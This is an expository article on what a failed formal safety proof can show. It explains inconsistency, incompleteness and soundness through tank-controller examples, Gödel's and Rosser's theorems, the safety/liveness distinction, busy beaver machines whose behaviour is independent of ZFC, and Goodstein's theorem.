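# Incompleteness versus inconsistency when a formal safety proof fails

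## What is a formal safety proof, and what do consistency, completeness and soundness mean?

A formal safety proof is a derivation, from written axioms, of the claim that a system never enters a forbidden state. The system may be a pump controller, an operating system or a program that chooses a robot's movements. Lamport (1977) introduced "safety" and "liveness" as names for properties of programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. He also distinguished formal proofs, which a computer can check, from informal proofs, which have to convince an intelligent and sceptical human.

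Suppose engineers have described the controller of a chemical reactor in axioms. Some axioms fix the controller's starting state, others fix how each state leads to the next, and the rest are ordinary arithmetic, for reasoning about temperatures and counters. The engineers spend months trying to derive the sentence "the controller never enters the bad state" with good theorem-proving software, but find no derivation. Nobody has seen the controller misbehave either. The axioms may contradict one another, or the claim may be true but the axioms too weak to prove it. The claim may also be false because of a step that nobody has simulated, or it may have a proof that nobody has found. Telling these cases apart requires some terms from logic, most of which can be explained with school arithmetic.

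A much smaller controller gives an example of a successful proof. It manages a tank that holds 10 litres and starts at 0. Once a second, the controller reads the level. If the level is below 8 litres, it lets in 3, and otherwise it lets out 5. The bad state is a level above 10. The levels run 0, 3, 6, 9, 4, 7, 10, 5, 8, 3 and so on. To prove that the tank never overflows, we only need to check that the level starts at 10 or below and that no step takes it from there to above 10. The level is always a whole number, so a level below 8 is at most 7 and rises to at most 10, while a level from 8 to 10 falls. By induction, the level never exceeds 10.

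The condition "the level is at most 10" is an inductive invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every possible step preserves it. Lamport's method relies on such conditions. In the first example of the 1977 paper, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them while another takes messages out, and the two may take their steps in any order. To prove that the number of messages stays between 0 and *b*, Lamport attaches a condition to each point in each process's flowchart, then shows that each process's steps preserve its own conditions and never make the other's false. Lamport wanted proofs because several processes can take their steps in too many different orders for anyone to test them all.

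### Formal systems

The tank argument used induction and facts about numbers without stating either explicitly. A formal system makes all such assumptions explicit. It consists of a language, axioms and inference rules, specified so that a computer can check whether a text is a valid proof. Below, T stands for such a system containing basic arithmetic. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

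The weakest system that logicians usually consider in this area is Robinson arithmetic, or Q. It has a symbol 0, a symbol S for "plus one" (the successor), and symbols for addition and multiplication. Four of its axioms are enough for the examples below:

- 0 is not the successor of any number;
- different numbers have different successors;
- *x* + 0 = *x*;
- *x* + S*y* = S(*x* + *y*).

In this notation, 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. The proof of 1 + 1 = 2 takes two steps. The fourth axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the third turns S0 + 0 into S0, so the right side becomes SS0.

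A sentence is *provable* in T if T derives it, and *refutable* in T if T derives its negation. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 is provable in Q, and 2 = 1 is refutable in Q. If SS0 equalled S0, then S0 would equal 0 by the second axiom, but the first axiom rules that out.

T is *inconsistent* if it proves some sentence and its negation, and *consistent* otherwise. Adding 2 = 1 to Q as an axiom makes it inconsistent. T is *complete* if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, and *incomplete* otherwise. Presburger arithmetic, which describes the natural numbers with addition but not multiplication, is complete, while Q is incomplete.

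A sentence that T neither proves nor refutes is *independent* of T. A simple example for Q is "no number is its own successor". Heck (2022), in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems*, shows that Q cannot prove this sentence by building a structure in which every axiom of Q holds and the sentence fails. The structure consists of the natural numbers and one extra object, for which Heck picks Augustus Caesar. Caesar is his own successor, and every sum or product that involves him equals Caesar, except that multiplying by 0 gives 0. Valid inference rules never lead from sentences that hold in a structure to one that fails there, so Q cannot prove the sentence. Q cannot refute it either, because the axioms of Q also hold of the ordinary natural numbers, where the sentence is true.

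Yet Q proves every case of it (0 ≠ 1, 1 ≠ 2, 2 ≠ 3, and so on), but not the one sentence that covers all the cases.

T is *sound* if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Q is sound, but adding the axiom "some number is its own successor" gives a system that is consistent and *unsound*. It is consistent because the structure with Caesar in it satisfies all the axioms, and no structure can satisfy both a sentence and its negation. It is unsound because the added axiom is false of the natural numbers. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound, so an engineer who has made sure that the axioms contain no contradiction may still have axioms that are wrong.

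### Truth and provability

In the definition of soundness, "true" means true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, with ordinary addition and multiplication. Logicians call this structure the standard model of arithmetic. A model of T is any structure in which the axioms of T hold. The numbers with Caesar added are a non-standard model of Q.

Whether a sentence is provable depends on the choice of axioms, but whether it is true of the natural numbers does not. "No number is its own successor" is unprovable in Q but provable in Peano arithmetic, the usual system for number theory, which adds induction to Q. The proof is that 0 is not its own successor, and if *n* is not its own successor then neither is *n* + 1, so no number is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* corrects the common misreading that Gödel discovered truths which cannot be proved at all. Any sentence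 is provable in some system, if only one that has it as an axiom, so a claim that a sentence is unprovable needs to specify the system.

Taking every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom would close the gap. The resulting theory, called true arithmetic, is both sound and complete, but it is not a formal system in the sense above because no program can decide which sentences belong to it. The engineers therefore cannot use it, since they would have no general way to check whether a line in a purported proof is a legitimate axiom.

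"Complete" and "sound" each have a second meaning, which applies to methods of deduction instead of sets of axioms, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out. A method of deduction is sound if it proves only sentences that hold under every interpretation, and complete if it proves all of them. Gödel's completeness theorem uses "complete" in this second sense. It was the main theorem of his 1929 dissertation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, and it concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some". The theorem guarantees that if a sentence holds in every model of some axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. The incompleteness theorems followed in 1931, and the first shows that every consistent T leaves some sentence independent. This does not conflict with the completeness theorem, because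 an independent sentence, even one that is true of the natural numbers, fails in at least one model of T.

### A program's run as a number

Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, but they can describe a running controller through Gödel's technique of coding. Gödel gave each symbol a number, then coded a string of symbols as a single number by using the symbol numbers as exponents of successive primes. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives "0" the number 1 and "=" the number 5, so the string "0=0" becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the string from 2430. Gödel coded proofs this way too, which turned questions about what T proves into questions about numbers.

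The same trick works for runs. The tank's first three levels are 0, 3 and 6. Adding one to each level, so that even a level of 0 contributes a factor, gives the exponents 1, 4 and 7, and the code is 2¹ × 3⁴ × 5⁷ = 12,656,250. A real program's state is more complicated, because it includes the contents of memory and the current place in the code, but it is still a finite list that can be coded as one number. A finite run is a list of such states, so it can be coded as one number too.

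A computer can factor any number and read off the states it codes, if any. It can then check whether the first state is a permitted start, whether each later state follows from the one before by the controller's rules, and whether the last state is bad. This check always finishes. Logicians have proved that for every relation a computer can decide in this way, the language of arithmetic has a formula that is true of exactly the numbers that satisfy the relation. The safety claim therefore translates into the purely arithmetical statement that no number codes a permitted run that ends in the bad state.

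For a controller like the tank's, which has only one possible run, the claim simplifies to "for every step *t*, step *t* is fine". When the controller responds to sensors or users, many histories are possible at each moment, so *t* must range over codes of finite histories instead of clock seconds. Both claims have the form logicians call Π1, which is a "for every" in front of a condition that a bounded calculation can settle. The law that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x* for all numbers is another Π1 sentence.

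A computer can settle each instance, and so can T. With a suitable formula for "step *t* is fine", every consistent system that contains Q proves the true instances and refutes any false ones. But there are infinitely many instances, and a system can prove every instance of a Π1 sentence without proving the sentence itself, as the example "no number is its own successor" showed. The tank doesn't have this problem because its level at step 9 is 3, as it was at step 1, so the run repeats from there and ten calculations settle the question. But a program whose counters or stored data can grow without limit may never repeat a state, and Lamport's method explicitly allows variables with infinitely many possible values.

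The translation works only if a program can tell whether a state is bad. A program can easily check whether "the tank holds more than 10 litres", but it can check whether "the system does harm" only after somebody has written a test for harm that a program can apply to a coded state. Any conclusion drawn from the Π1 form then applies to the claim as defined by that test, which may not be the claim people cared about.

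### Safety and liveness

A tank that always stays empty never overflows, but engineers usually also want something good to happen eventually. The claim that it will is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the standard definition in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. For a safety property, every run that violates it has some finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, gives the example of the claim that a variable *x* equals 3 at some point. However long *x* has taken other values, it could still equal 3 in the next state, so no finite part of the run can refute the claim.

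Some safety properties sound like claims that something good will happen. "The alarm sounds within ten seconds of overheating" is a safety property because, once ten seconds pass without an alarm, nothing later can undo the violation. Without the deadline, it would be a liveness property. Many practical requirements combine the two. A fully correct program must never stop with a wrong answer, which is safety, and it must stop, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

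A safety proof uses an invariant, as in the tank example. A liveness proof typically uses a quantity, such as the number of items left to process, that keeps shrinking until the good event occurs and cannot shrink forever.

They also differ as sentences of arithmetic. For a controller with a single run, "the controller reaches its goal at some step" has the Σ1 form "there is a *t* such that step *t* is the goal". If it is true, one calculation can establish it, for example by showing that the tank is full at step 6. Once inputs vary, a liveness claim usually takes the Π2 form "for every input there is a step at which the good thing happens". The claim that a program halts on every permitted input has this form, and a single run can neither establish nor refute it.

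With a safety property, by contrast, a single calculation can disprove the claim but not prove it. A false safety claim has a counterexample, a particular input or step at which it fails, and a computer that checks the values of *t* in order will eventually reach it. Running the tank for a year checks about 31.5 million steps and leaves infinitely many unchecked, which is why the engineers wanted a proof.

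## Can a failed proof show that the axioms contradict each other?

Failing to find a proof is no sign that the reactor engineers' axioms contradict one another. Contradictory axioms prove every sentence, so they would prove the safety claim too. If the engineers learned that no proof exists, they would know that their axioms are consistent.

The tank controller shows how a contradiction yields a safety proof. Suppose one engineer writes that the controller lets in 3 litres whenever the level is below 8, and a colleague writes that it lets out 5 whenever the level is above 6. The levels run 0, 3, 6, 9, 4 without trouble, but at step 5 the level is 7 and both rules apply. The axioms then prove that the level at step 6 is 10 and also that it is 2, so they prove 10 = 2. Four lines lead from there to the safety claim:

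1. 10 = 2, from the two rules.
2. 10 ≠ 2, from the axioms of arithmetic.
3. Either 10 = 2 or the tank never overflows, from line 1, because an "or" sentence holds as soon as one half of it does.
4. The tank never overflows, from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first half of line 3.

The same four lines can prove any claim. If we replace "the tank never overflows" with "the tank overflows at step 1", they prove that too. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician.

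It follows that T is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove. An inconsistent T proves every sentence, and a T that proves every sentence proves both 0 = 1 and its negation. For example, Heck's structure containing Augustus Caesar shows that Q cannot prove "no number is its own successor", so Q is consistent.

### No proof exists, or nobody has found one

The engineers know only that they have searched for a proof and found none, so one may still exist.

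A computer can check whether a text is a proof in T, so a program can test every possible text, shortest first, to see whether it proves the safety claim. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it, but this may take far too long to be useful, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols. Real theorem provers search much more efficiently, but one that stops at its time limit has still covered only some of the possibilities.

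If no proof exists, the search program runs forever, and the engineers have no general procedure for finding this out in advance. Suppose that T is sound and that some procedure could always determine whether T proves a given sentence. We could then apply it to the sentence "this program halts" for any computer program. If the program halts, the steps of its run can be written out as a proof in T. If it never halts, the sentence is false, so a sound T does not prove it. The procedure would therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A more careful argument covers every consistent T. An inconsistent T does have such a procedure, because it proves every sentence and the answer is always "provable".

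People can still show that a particular sentence is unprovable, as Heck did, but this sometimes takes decades. In 1937 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a set theory called New Foundations, and some logicians suspected that it was inconsistent. *On the consistency of Quine's New foundations for mathematical logic* (Rosser, 1939) describes several attempts to derive a contradiction and explains why each failed. Rosser worked in a stronger system, made by adding a rule to Quine's, so there were more ways to derive a contradiction. The failures left the question open, since another method might have worked.

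The mathematician Randall Holmes had claimed a consistency proof since 2010, according to the code repository *New Foundations is consistent*. In a paper of the same name, Wilshaw (2024) presents a version of that proof whose difficult part the proof checker Lean has accepted. The proof constructs a model of a related theory, meaning a structure that satisfies its axioms. A theory with a model is consistent, and this one is consistent if and only if New Foundations is, so the contradiction that Rosser looked for does not exist.

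The construction takes place within ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, so it shows only that New Foundations is consistent if ZFC is. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove that New Foundations is consistent even if that were false, for the same reason that the clashing tank rules prove the tank safe.

### What a search can reveal

Suppose the engineers run two searches side by side, one for a proof of the safety claim and one for a refutation. There are four possibilities:

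| What T does with the safety claim | Is T consistent? | What the searches eventually find |
|---|---|---|
| Proves it only | Yes | A proof |
| Refutes it only | Yes | A refutation |
| Proves and refutes it | No | A proof and a refutation |
| Neither | Yes | Nothing |

If both searches have run for a month and found nothing, all four possibilities remain. The claim may be independent of T, or T may be inconsistent and both derivations too long for the searches to have reached.

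If the engineers find a proof, they know that the claim is provable, but not that T is consistent, because they might later find a refutation. If they find both, T is inconsistent. Continuing the searches can never establish that the claim is independent, because however long they have found nothing, they might still find a proof or a refutation later.

If T is sound and refutes the safety claim, the controller reaches the bad state at some step, and running it for long enough will reveal that step. But an unsound T can refute a true claim even if it is consistent. For example, Q with the added axiom "some number is its own successor" is consistent, but it refutes the true claim that no number is its own successor.

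A long search that finds no proof is, if anything, slight evidence that T is consistent, because contradictory axioms would prove every statement, including the safety claim. The evidence is only slight because a search aimed at the safety claim may never combine the axioms that contradict each other.

### Three meanings of "contradiction"

People who work on safety proofs use "contradiction" for three different situations, and confusing them makes a failed proof look like a fault in the axioms.

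The axioms may contradict each other, as the two tank rules did when they implied 10 = 2. If so, T is inconsistent, and the engineers have to repair it before they can rely on any proof in it.

The safety claim may instead contradict a correct description of the system. Suppose the axioms correctly describe a tank controller that lets in 3 litres whenever the level is below 9 and otherwise lets out 5. The levels now run 0, 3, 6, 9, 4, 7, 10, 5, 8, 11, so the tank overflows at step 9. T proves this and thereby refutes the safety claim. Adding "the tank never overflows" to these axioms would make them inconsistent, but the original axioms are consistent and even sound, so it is the controller that needs repair.

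In a proof by contradiction, the engineers assume that the system is unsafe and try to derive something impossible. For the original tank, which switches at 8 litres, they would assume that the level exceeds 10 litres at some step and consider the first such step. It can't be step 0, because the tank is empty then, so there is a previous step, at which the level is at most 10 litres. But the controller never takes the level from 10 litres or below to above 10. This contradicts the assumption, so the tank never overflows.

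Suppose the engineers try the same method on the reactor and reach no contradiction. T proves the safety claim exactly when T together with "the system is unsafe" is inconsistent, so this means only that they have not proved the claim. It does not show that the reactor is unsafe or that something is wrong with the axioms. For example, the tank argument relies on there being a *first* step at which the level is too high, which is a form of induction. Without an induction axiom, the engineers cannot complete that argument, even though the tank is just as safe.

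If the axioms contradicted each other, the attempt would have succeeded, because the contradiction would be derivable whatever the engineers assumed. Some automated provers add the negation of the claim to the axioms and search for a contradiction. If the axioms already contradict each other, such a prover can report success without using the negated claim.

If the engineers establish that "the system is unsafe" is consistent with their axioms, they know that T cannot prove the safety claim. They still don't know that the system is unsafe, because a false sentence can be consistent with the axioms. For example, "some number is its own successor" is false of the natural numbers but consistent with Robinson arithmetic (Q).

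### How logicians found inconsistent systems

Logicians have found contradictions in several serious proposals for the foundations of mathematics. In each case, they derived the contradiction from the axioms rather than inferring it from a failed proof.

The best-known case is the system Gottlob Frege built to derive arithmetic from logic, which he began publishing in 1893. Under his basic law V, two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. The extension of a concept is roughly the class of things that fall under it. In Frege's system, the law implies that every concept has a class containing exactly the things that fall under it.

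Bertrand Russell considered the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If this class is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If it is not a member, it meets the condition, so it is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* recounts that Russell found the paradox in 1901 while studying Georg Cantor's proof that there is no largest infinite number, and wrote to Frege about it on 16 June 1902. The second volume was already in press. Frege answered that law V was false and hurriedly added an appendix about the paradox.

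Law V produces the contradiction only in combination with other parts of the system. Terence Parsons proved in 1987 that a version of it is consistent in first-order logic, where sentences can generalise about objects but not about concepts. When axioms contradict each other, none may be wrong in every setting, and removing any one of several might restore consistency.

An attempt to strengthen a weak system can make it inconsistent, as happened to Quine. New Foundations guarantees mathematical induction only for properties whose formulas pass a certain test of their form. Forster (2026) explains in *Ordinals in Quine's ML and the Burali-Forti Paradox* that Quine saw this as a defect and tried to fix it in *Mathematical Logic* (1940). The new system added classes, which are collections that need not be sets, and defined the natural numbers as the things that belong to every class containing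 0 and closed under adding one. This gives induction for every property that defines a class. Quine also wanted the natural numbers to form a set, so the axioms had to let definitions of sets refer to all classes. Forster's best guess is that having a set of natural numbers attracted Quine to this more permissive rule.

The same rule allows a set of all ordinals of a certain kind. Ordinals measure the length of well-orderings, which are orderings in which every non-empty collection has a first member. They begin 0, 1, 2 and continue past all the finite numbers. With the stronger induction, Quine's system proves that the ordinals below any ordinal *α*, taken in order, have length *α*. The ordinals in the set, taken in order, also have a length, Ω, which is itself in the set. The ordinals below Ω then have length Ω, the same as the whole set. This is impossible, because a well-ordering is always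 longer than any part of it that stops early.

This is the Burali-Forti paradox, which Cesare Burali-Forti found in its original version in 1897. Rosser derived it in Quine's new system, the one in *Mathematical Logic*, and published the result in 1942. Roger Lyndon had found it independently. Hao Wang then traced the fault to the permissive rule, which Quine restricted in the second edition. Rosser also looked for contradictions in Quine's New Foundations. His derivation showed at once that the system in *Mathematical Logic* was inconsistent, but whether New Foundations was consistent remained unknown until somebody built a model.

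A version of the same paradox revealed an inconsistency in the first type theory of Per Martin-Löf, a logician who wanted a formal system for constructive mathematics. One of its axioms introduced a type of all types, which was also an object of that type. In *An Intuitionistic Theory of Types* (1972), Martin-Löf thanks Jean-Yves Girard for showing that this axiom leads to a contradiction. He calls the resulting change drastic, because the theory lost much of its strength.

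In type theory, a proposition corresponds to a type, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. Explosion therefore means that every type has an object. The logician Palmgren describes the inconsistency of the original theory this way, as every set being inhabited. Lean avoids the problem by arranging its types in levels, so that the type of all types at one level belongs to the next level up. *Girard's paradox*, in Lean's mathematical library mathlib, is a computer-checked version of Girard's argument and proves that no level can contain itself. It includes Girard's assumptions in the theorem's statement instead of adding them as axioms, since false axioms of this kind would let Lean prove anything.

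### Logics without explosion

Some logicians reject the rule that a contradiction implies every statement. Their logics are called paraconsistent. One motivation is reasoning from large databases, which may contain contradictory entries because of typing mistakes or conflicting sources. Under the rule these logicians reject, a single contradiction would justify answering "yes" to every question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cleaning the data is not a complete solution, because no general algorithm can detect every logical falsehood.

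A simple example is the logic LP, which Graham Priest introduced in 1979. In LP a sentence can be true, false or both, and an inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is only false. Suppose that "10 = 2" is both true and false, while "the tank never overflows" is only false. Then "10 ≠ 2" is also both, and so is "either 10 = 2 or the tank never overflows". The first three lines of the tank argument are all at least true, but the fourth is only false, so the last step is invalid in LP. The ordinary inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" is also invalid in LP. It is the only inference rule in the definition of proof that Nesterov attributes to David Hilbert in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). Other paraconsistent logics restore it by adding a different kind of "if".

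In a paraconsistent system, an unprovable sentence shows only that the system does not prove everything. The axioms may still contradict each other. We therefore learn even less from a failed safety proof than we would in classical logic, because contradictory axioms no longer guarantee that a proof exists. Finding both a proof and a refutation of the same sentence still shows that the system is inconsistent, although its other theorems may remain useful. Most proof checkers, including Lean, use classical or intuitionistic logic, and in both a contradiction proves every sentence.

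## When is an unprovable safety property true?

A safety property is true whenever T does not refute it. So if somebody showed that the reactor claim is independent of the engineers' axioms, the engineers would know that the controller never enters the bad state, even though their axioms cannot prove it.

The faulty tank controller, which lets in 3 litres whenever the level is below 9, shows why. It overflows at step 9, and nine small calculations confirm this. T contains arithmetic, so it can reproduce the calculations as a proof of "step 9 is not fine", much as Q proves 1 + 1 = 2. From this, T can prove "not every step is fine". The same argument applies to any false safety property, because each has a counterexample that a finite calculation confirms, and T can reproduce that calculation however long it is. T therefore refutes every false safety property, so any that it does not refute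 is true.

T proves every true sentence of the form "there is a *t* such that ..." if a bounded calculation can decide the condition after "such that". Logicians call this Σ1-completeness.

If T is consistent, every safety property it proves is true. T refutes every false safety property, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved one. This holds even if T is unsound. For example, Q with the false axiom "some number is its own successor" refutes a true safety property, but because it is consistent it never proves a false one. The guarantee covers only the arithmetical sentence. If the engineers wrote down the wrong switching level, T might correctly prove that the tank they described never overflows, even though the tank they built does.

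The philosopher Peter Smith (2009) applied the argument to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short calculation can check each case, so the conjecture has the same form as a safety property. Showing that T neither proves nor refutes the conjecture would therefore prove it. Likewise, showing that the reactor claim is independent of T would prove the claim, though with assumptions that T lacks.

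### Gödel's first theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that, for every consistent T, at least one safety property can be neither proved nor disproved in T. Its proof constructs a sentence G that is true exactly when T does not prove it.

The construction fills a formula's blank with the formula's own code number. Suppose that the formula "__ is even" has the code 500. Filling the blank with the formula's own code gives the sentence "500 is even". A computer can do this to any formula with one blank, so arithmetic can describe the operation. Now take the following formula and call its code *p*:

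> No number codes a proof in T of the sentence you get by filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own code.

Filling its blank with *p* gives G:

> No number codes a proof in T of the sentence formed by filling the blank in formula number *p* with that formula's own code.

G describes itself, because G is the result of doing this to formula number *p*. So G is true exactly when T does not prove G.

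If T is sound, G is independent of T. If T proved G, then G would be false, but a sound T proves nothing false. So T does not prove G, which makes G true, and a sound T does not refute a true sentence. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls this kind of argument "semantic" because it relies on the truth of what T proves. Gödel's own version is "syntactic" and relies only on which proofs exist.

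Assume only that T is consistent, and suppose it proves G. The proof has some code number *n*. A computer can check that *n* codes a proof of G, so T proves that it does. But G implies that no number codes a proof of G, so T also proves that *n* does not. T would then be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G, so G is true.

Gödel needed a stronger assumption than consistency to show that T does not refute G either. Suppose that T is consistent and refutes G. Then T proves that some number codes a proof of G. But no number does, because a consistent T does not prove G. T also proves this separately for each number, so it proves that 0 does not code a proof of G, that 1 does not, and so on.

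T may still be consistent. A proof is finite, so it can rule out only finitely many numbers one by one, and T need not have a proof that rules them all out together. Logicians call a system *ω-inconsistent* if it proves that some number has a property while proving of each particular number that it does not. Q with the axiom "some number is its own successor" is an example. Heck's structure showed that it is consistent, but it proves 0 ≠ 1, 1 ≠ 2 and so on for every number.

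Gödel assumed that T is ω-consistent, meaning not ω-inconsistent. Under that assumption T neither proves nor refutes G.

G is itself a safety property of a program that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, where the bad event is finding a number that codes a proof of G. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a survey of small programs that run for a very long time, gives a similar example. A program lists the theorems of T and stops if it finds one that amounts to "this program never stops". If T proved that sentence, the program would find it and stop. T could then also prove that the program stops, by reproducing the run, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, the program runs forever and T cannot prove that it does.

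### Rosser's sentence

In 1936 Rosser showed that consistency is enough. He used the same technique of filling a blank to build a different sentence, R, which amounts to "for every proof of R in T, there is a proof of R's negation with a smaller code number".

Suppose T is consistent and proves R, and let *n* be the code of the proof. Since T is consistent, it has no proof of R's negation. Only finitely many numbers are smaller than *n*, so T can prove that none of them codes such a proof. T therefore proves that R has a proof with no smaller-numbered proof of its negation, which contradicts R. So T also proves R's negation, contrary to the assumption that T is consistent.

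Now suppose that T is consistent and refutes R, and let *m* be the code of the refutation. Because T is consistent, it has no proof of R, and T can prove that no number up to *m* codes one by checking each number. T can therefore prove that any proof of R has a code larger than *m*, which codes a proof of R's negation. So T proves that every proof of R comes with a smaller-numbered proof of its negation. That statement is R itself, so T proves both R and its negation and is again inconsistent.

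Both halves of Rosser's argument require checking only finitely many numbers. Gödel's argument needed ω-consistency because it required ruling out every number as the code of a proof of G.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a program could write out the independent sentence from a specification of T. The engineers could add it to T as an axiom, but the stronger system would have an independent sentence of its own.

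### Liveness properties

Whether a liveness property is true can depend on more than T's consistency. One example is the claim that a controller with a single run reaches its goal at some step. If the claim is true, a finite calculation confirms it, so T proves it. Therefore, if T does not prove the claim, as when the claim is independent of T, the claim is false. An independent safety property, by contrast, is always true.

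A proof of such a claim is also less reliable than a safety proof. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA). If PA is consistent, the program never stops, but by Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove this. We can therefore add the axiom "the program stops" to PA without creating a contradiction. The new system proves that the program stops, even though it runs forever.

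In any model of this system, the program halts only at a non-standard step, which comes after steps 0, 1, 2 and every other step a real program could reach. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) cites an argument that ZFC may also prove that some program halts when it really runs forever.

Most liveness claims about useful systems concern every permitted input. If such a claim is independent, it may be true or false. Goodstein's theorem, explained below, is true and independent of PA. A false example concerns a program that ignores its input and searches for a contradiction in PA. The claim that this program stops on every input is false, but PA does not refute it.

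The table shows what follows from each verdict, and on what assumption.

| What T does with the claim | Safety: "every step is fine" | Liveness, single run: "some step reaches the goal" | Liveness, every input: "for every input, some step reaches the goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves it only | True if T is consistent | True if T is sound | True if T is sound |
| Refutes it only | False if T is sound | False if T is consistent | False if T is sound |
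| Neither | True | False | True or false |

The bottom row needs no assumption about consistency, because a system that leaves any sentence unproved is consistent. Most entries that mention soundness require only that T never proves that a program halts when it actually runs forever, which is weaker than full soundness. The exception is a refutation of a claim about every input, which requires a stronger condition.

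Adding a deadline therefore changes what independence implies. "Every request eventually gets an answer" may be false even if it is independent of T, but if "every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is independent of T, it is true.

### A program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC

Almost all ordinary mathematics can be carried out in ZFC, so if ZFC cannot settle how a program behaves, the usual methods of proof cannot either. One such program lists every possible proof in ZFC and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The claim that it never halts is a safety property, and it is true exactly when ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can prove this claim only if ZFC is inconsistent.

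The program can be small. Researchers write it as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A finite table specifies what the machine does for each combination of current state and symbol read. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov published it on 21 October 2026, with a verification in the proof checker Rocq that he wrote using the AI system Claude. With two symbols, 215 states need only 430 table entries.

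Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine in 2016, with 7,910 states. It looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs rather than searching for proofs directly, and its independence relies on a result for which the logician Harvey Friedman has published no proof. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had reduced the count to 432 states, and the record then fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026.

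One way to shrink the machine is to search a simpler theory that is inconsistent exactly when ZFC is. Wade's machine leaves out set theory's axiom of regularity. Elliot Glazer's 230-state machine, from 19 October, uses a theory that appears to have only one axiom schema, as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out on the social network Mathstodon. An axiom schema is a template that generates infinitely many axioms.

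Nobody knows how small such a machine can be. It needs at least six states, because researchers have determined BB(5), the most steps a five-state machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. We can settle whether a five-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. The same method would settle the 215-state machine if we knew BB(215), so a consistent ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that such a machine exists with at most 20 states.

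The number of states alone does not determine whether ZFC can settle a machine's behaviour. In a November post, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed a report of a 192-state machine that halts exactly when Quine's New Foundations is inconsistent. A contributor had found it with an OpenAI model three days earlier. New Foundations cannot prove that this machine runs forever, but ZFC can, because ZFC proves that New Foundations is consistent.

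Systems stronger than ZFC can likewise prove that the 215-state machine never halts. *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10* (SnO2WMaN, 2025) announced that a project to formalise logic had proved in Lean that ZFC is consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) later proved from fewer assumptions that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent. The proof uses only two of Lean's levels of types and the law of excluded middle, that every sentence is either true or false. Gödel showed in the 1930s that if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC.

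If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the 215-state machine runs forever, but if it is unsound, it might still prove, wrongly, that the machine halts. BusyBeaverWiki therefore assumes that the axioms are sound as well as consistent when it describes the question as independent. For a program that searches for a counterexample to Rosser's sentence for ZFC, consistency would be enough to establish independence.

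### Goodstein's theorem

Reuben Goodstein published a theorem in 1944 about sequences that grow enormously but always come back down to 0. To form such a sequence, write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on.

Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

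| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2 × 6² + 6 + 5 | ω² × 2 + ω + 5 |

This sequence also reaches 0, but only after more than 10^121,000,000 steps. Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. This is a liveness claim about a program that takes a starting number and computes the sequence until it reaches 0.

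Like most liveness proofs, this one uses a quantity that keeps decreasing. Here it is the ordinal in the last column of the table, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. Replacing one base with the next does not change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base in both cases. Subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller, even while the number grows. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the number must eventually reach 0.

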